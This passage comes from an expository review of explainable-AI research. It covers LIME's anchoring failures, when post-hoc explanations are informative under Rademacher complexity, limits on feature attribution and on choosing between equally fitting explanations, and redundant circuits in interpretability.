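Koriche and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the requirement that a surrogate match the model on the explained instance. LIME violated this requirement in all 160 tasks. The average gap between LIME's surrogate and the model's output ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 depending on the dataset, on a scale from −1 to 1. Extra samples bring LIME closer to the surrogate with the best weighted fit across the neighbourhood, but that surrogate may still violate anchoring.

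Anchoring probably works by changing which features an explanation selects. Unless some coefficients cancel exactly, an input has the same weighted sum as the applicant only if it matches the applicant on every selected feature, so the size of the coefficients doesn't affect relevance error. A feature with a strong average effect may improve the overall fit, but holding it fixed does little to preserve an approval if the feature counted against the applicant.

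The comparison favours the anchored methods, since their designers chose relevance as the goal and ran LIME with its default settings. LIME still has lower fidelity error on many of these datasets. Analysts can reasonably choose different explanations depending on whether they want to predict the model's output across the neighbourhood or find the features that sustain a particular decision. Collecting more samples will not give them the right explanation if the method is designed for the wrong goal.

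### Whether an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), ask what someone can learn about a model from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model $f$ might be. Learning its output at the explained instance $x_0$ leaves the functions

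$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Learning the explanation as well leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the members of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that have the same explanation at $x_0$. The explanation is *informative* if the second set is less complex than the first. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

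$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right].$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random inputs and each label $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. This is the *Rademacher complexity*.

Suppose the model is a straight line through 0 with a slope between −1 and 1, the explained instance is 0, and there is one random input between −1 and 1. The line that best matches a random label has a slope of 1 or −1, and its average match is 0.5. The gradient is informative because it leaves only one possible line, whose average match with a random label is 0.

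Now let the model be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The gradient at 0 is then uninformative, because the complexity is 1 both before and after we learn it. Whichever label the random input has, some function in the class matches it. We can then bend that function inside a tiny region around 0 to give it the required gradient there, without changing its value at the random input.

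If the model could be any differentiable function, even a million recorded outputs from nearby instances would not constrain its output at an untested input. An analyst who generalises from instances therefore assumes that the model does not vary too wildly between them.

The gradient becomes informative again if the slope is bounded and changes at no more than a fixed rate $\beta$. Within a distance $r$, the output can differ from the gradient's straight-line prediction by at most $\beta r^2/2$. If the gradient is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the output change at a distance of 0.1 must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, while at a distance of 1 it can be anything from 0 to 2. A bound on the slope alone is not enough. The provider of the explanation could instead guarantee that the gradient stays nearly the same throughout a stated region.

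Other explanations follow a similar pattern:

| Explanation | Models for which it is not informative | Models for which it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different decision | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | None of those studied | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |
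| A rule with some exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| A rule without exceptions | None of those studied | Trees of any depth |

For some of the tree results, the number of random inputs $n$ has to be large enough.

The explanations that remain informative for complicated models describe a whole region. For instance, if an input is the nearest one that gets a different decision, every closer input must get the original decision. But no finite number of queries can establish that for an arbitrary model.

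This test of informativeness is very strict. A rule that holds for 95% of matching applicants counts as uninformative when the model could be a tree of any depth, because some tree with that success rate can still fit any finite set of labels. Yet the rule is useful, because a new applicant from the same population who meets the condition has a 95% chance of approval. The test depends only on which functions are possible, not on how probable they are. A Bayesian analyst with a prior over functions can learn from an explanation that fails the test, though what they learn then depends heavily on the prior.

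Günther and colleagues also point to related results by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, whose *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties. For example, suppose two one-feature models are $x$ and $4x - 3x^2$, with 0 as the reference value and 1 as the explained instance. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any method whose attributions add up to the change in output, as Shapley values do, gives the feature an attribution of 1 in each model. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases the first output and decreases the second. The attribution doesn't distinguish these cases, but one query at 1.1 does, because the first model returns 1.1 and the second returns 0.77.

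### Two answers that fit equally well

When the available data can't separate two answers, there is a limit on how well any method can choose between them. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, states the limit for scientific explanations in general, and the proof is short. Suppose two candidates produce the same data with the same probabilities but imply incompatible answers, such as "only A matters" and "only B matters". Let $p_1$ be the probability that a method gives the first answer when it is correct, and $p_2$ the probability that it gives the second when that one is correct. The method sees the same data in both cases, so its answers have the same distribution in both. It can give only one answer at a time, and therefore

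$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1 - p_1) + (1 - p_2) \ge 1.$$

The two error probabilities add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least one half, and no method does better in the worst case than tossing a coin.

The proof does not depend on the number of instances, so the limit is the same for a million records along (2, 1) as for one. With $k$ incompatible answers, the same argument gives a worst-case error of at least $1 - 1/k$. Infinitely many values tie for the exact pair $(a, b)$, so $k$ can be arbitrarily large and this bound approaches 1.

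A prior can lower the average error without changing the worst case. If only A matters in nine out of ten models like the lender's, an analyst who always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time and wrong about every model in which only B matters. The limit applies only to single answers. An analyst who reports that either explanation fits, and that a query at (0, 1) would decide between them, makes no error. McCormick recommends this kind of report and warns that language models tend to compress several compatible explanations into one fluent account. A more capable language model with the same records would face the same limit.

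His example of data that do break a tie comes from Gregor Mendel's pea plants. After two generations of crosses, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appear in a ratio of 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and makes each pea round with probability 3/4 and, separately, yellow with probability 3/4. More peas from the same cross cannot distinguish the theory from the rule, but crossing the hybrids with wrinkled green plants can, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

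McCormick trained 60 neural networks on simulated data with and without the additional crosses, and measured how much they disagreed about the offspring of such a cross. With the additional crosses, the average disagreement among the best-fitting networks fell from 0.095 to 0.029. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the extra data included the cross in question, but the data helped because the rival explanations made different predictions about that cross.

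### Circuits inside a network

Full access to a model does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Researchers studying a network's internals often look for a *circuit*, a subset of its components that accounts for some behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. The paper attributes much of this to *overdetermination*, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. If a network has two such pathways, disabling either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, and an analyst who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters. Disabling both together would reveal the redundancy, so the paper recommends richer interventions. Both circuits are real, so neither is the only correct explanation.
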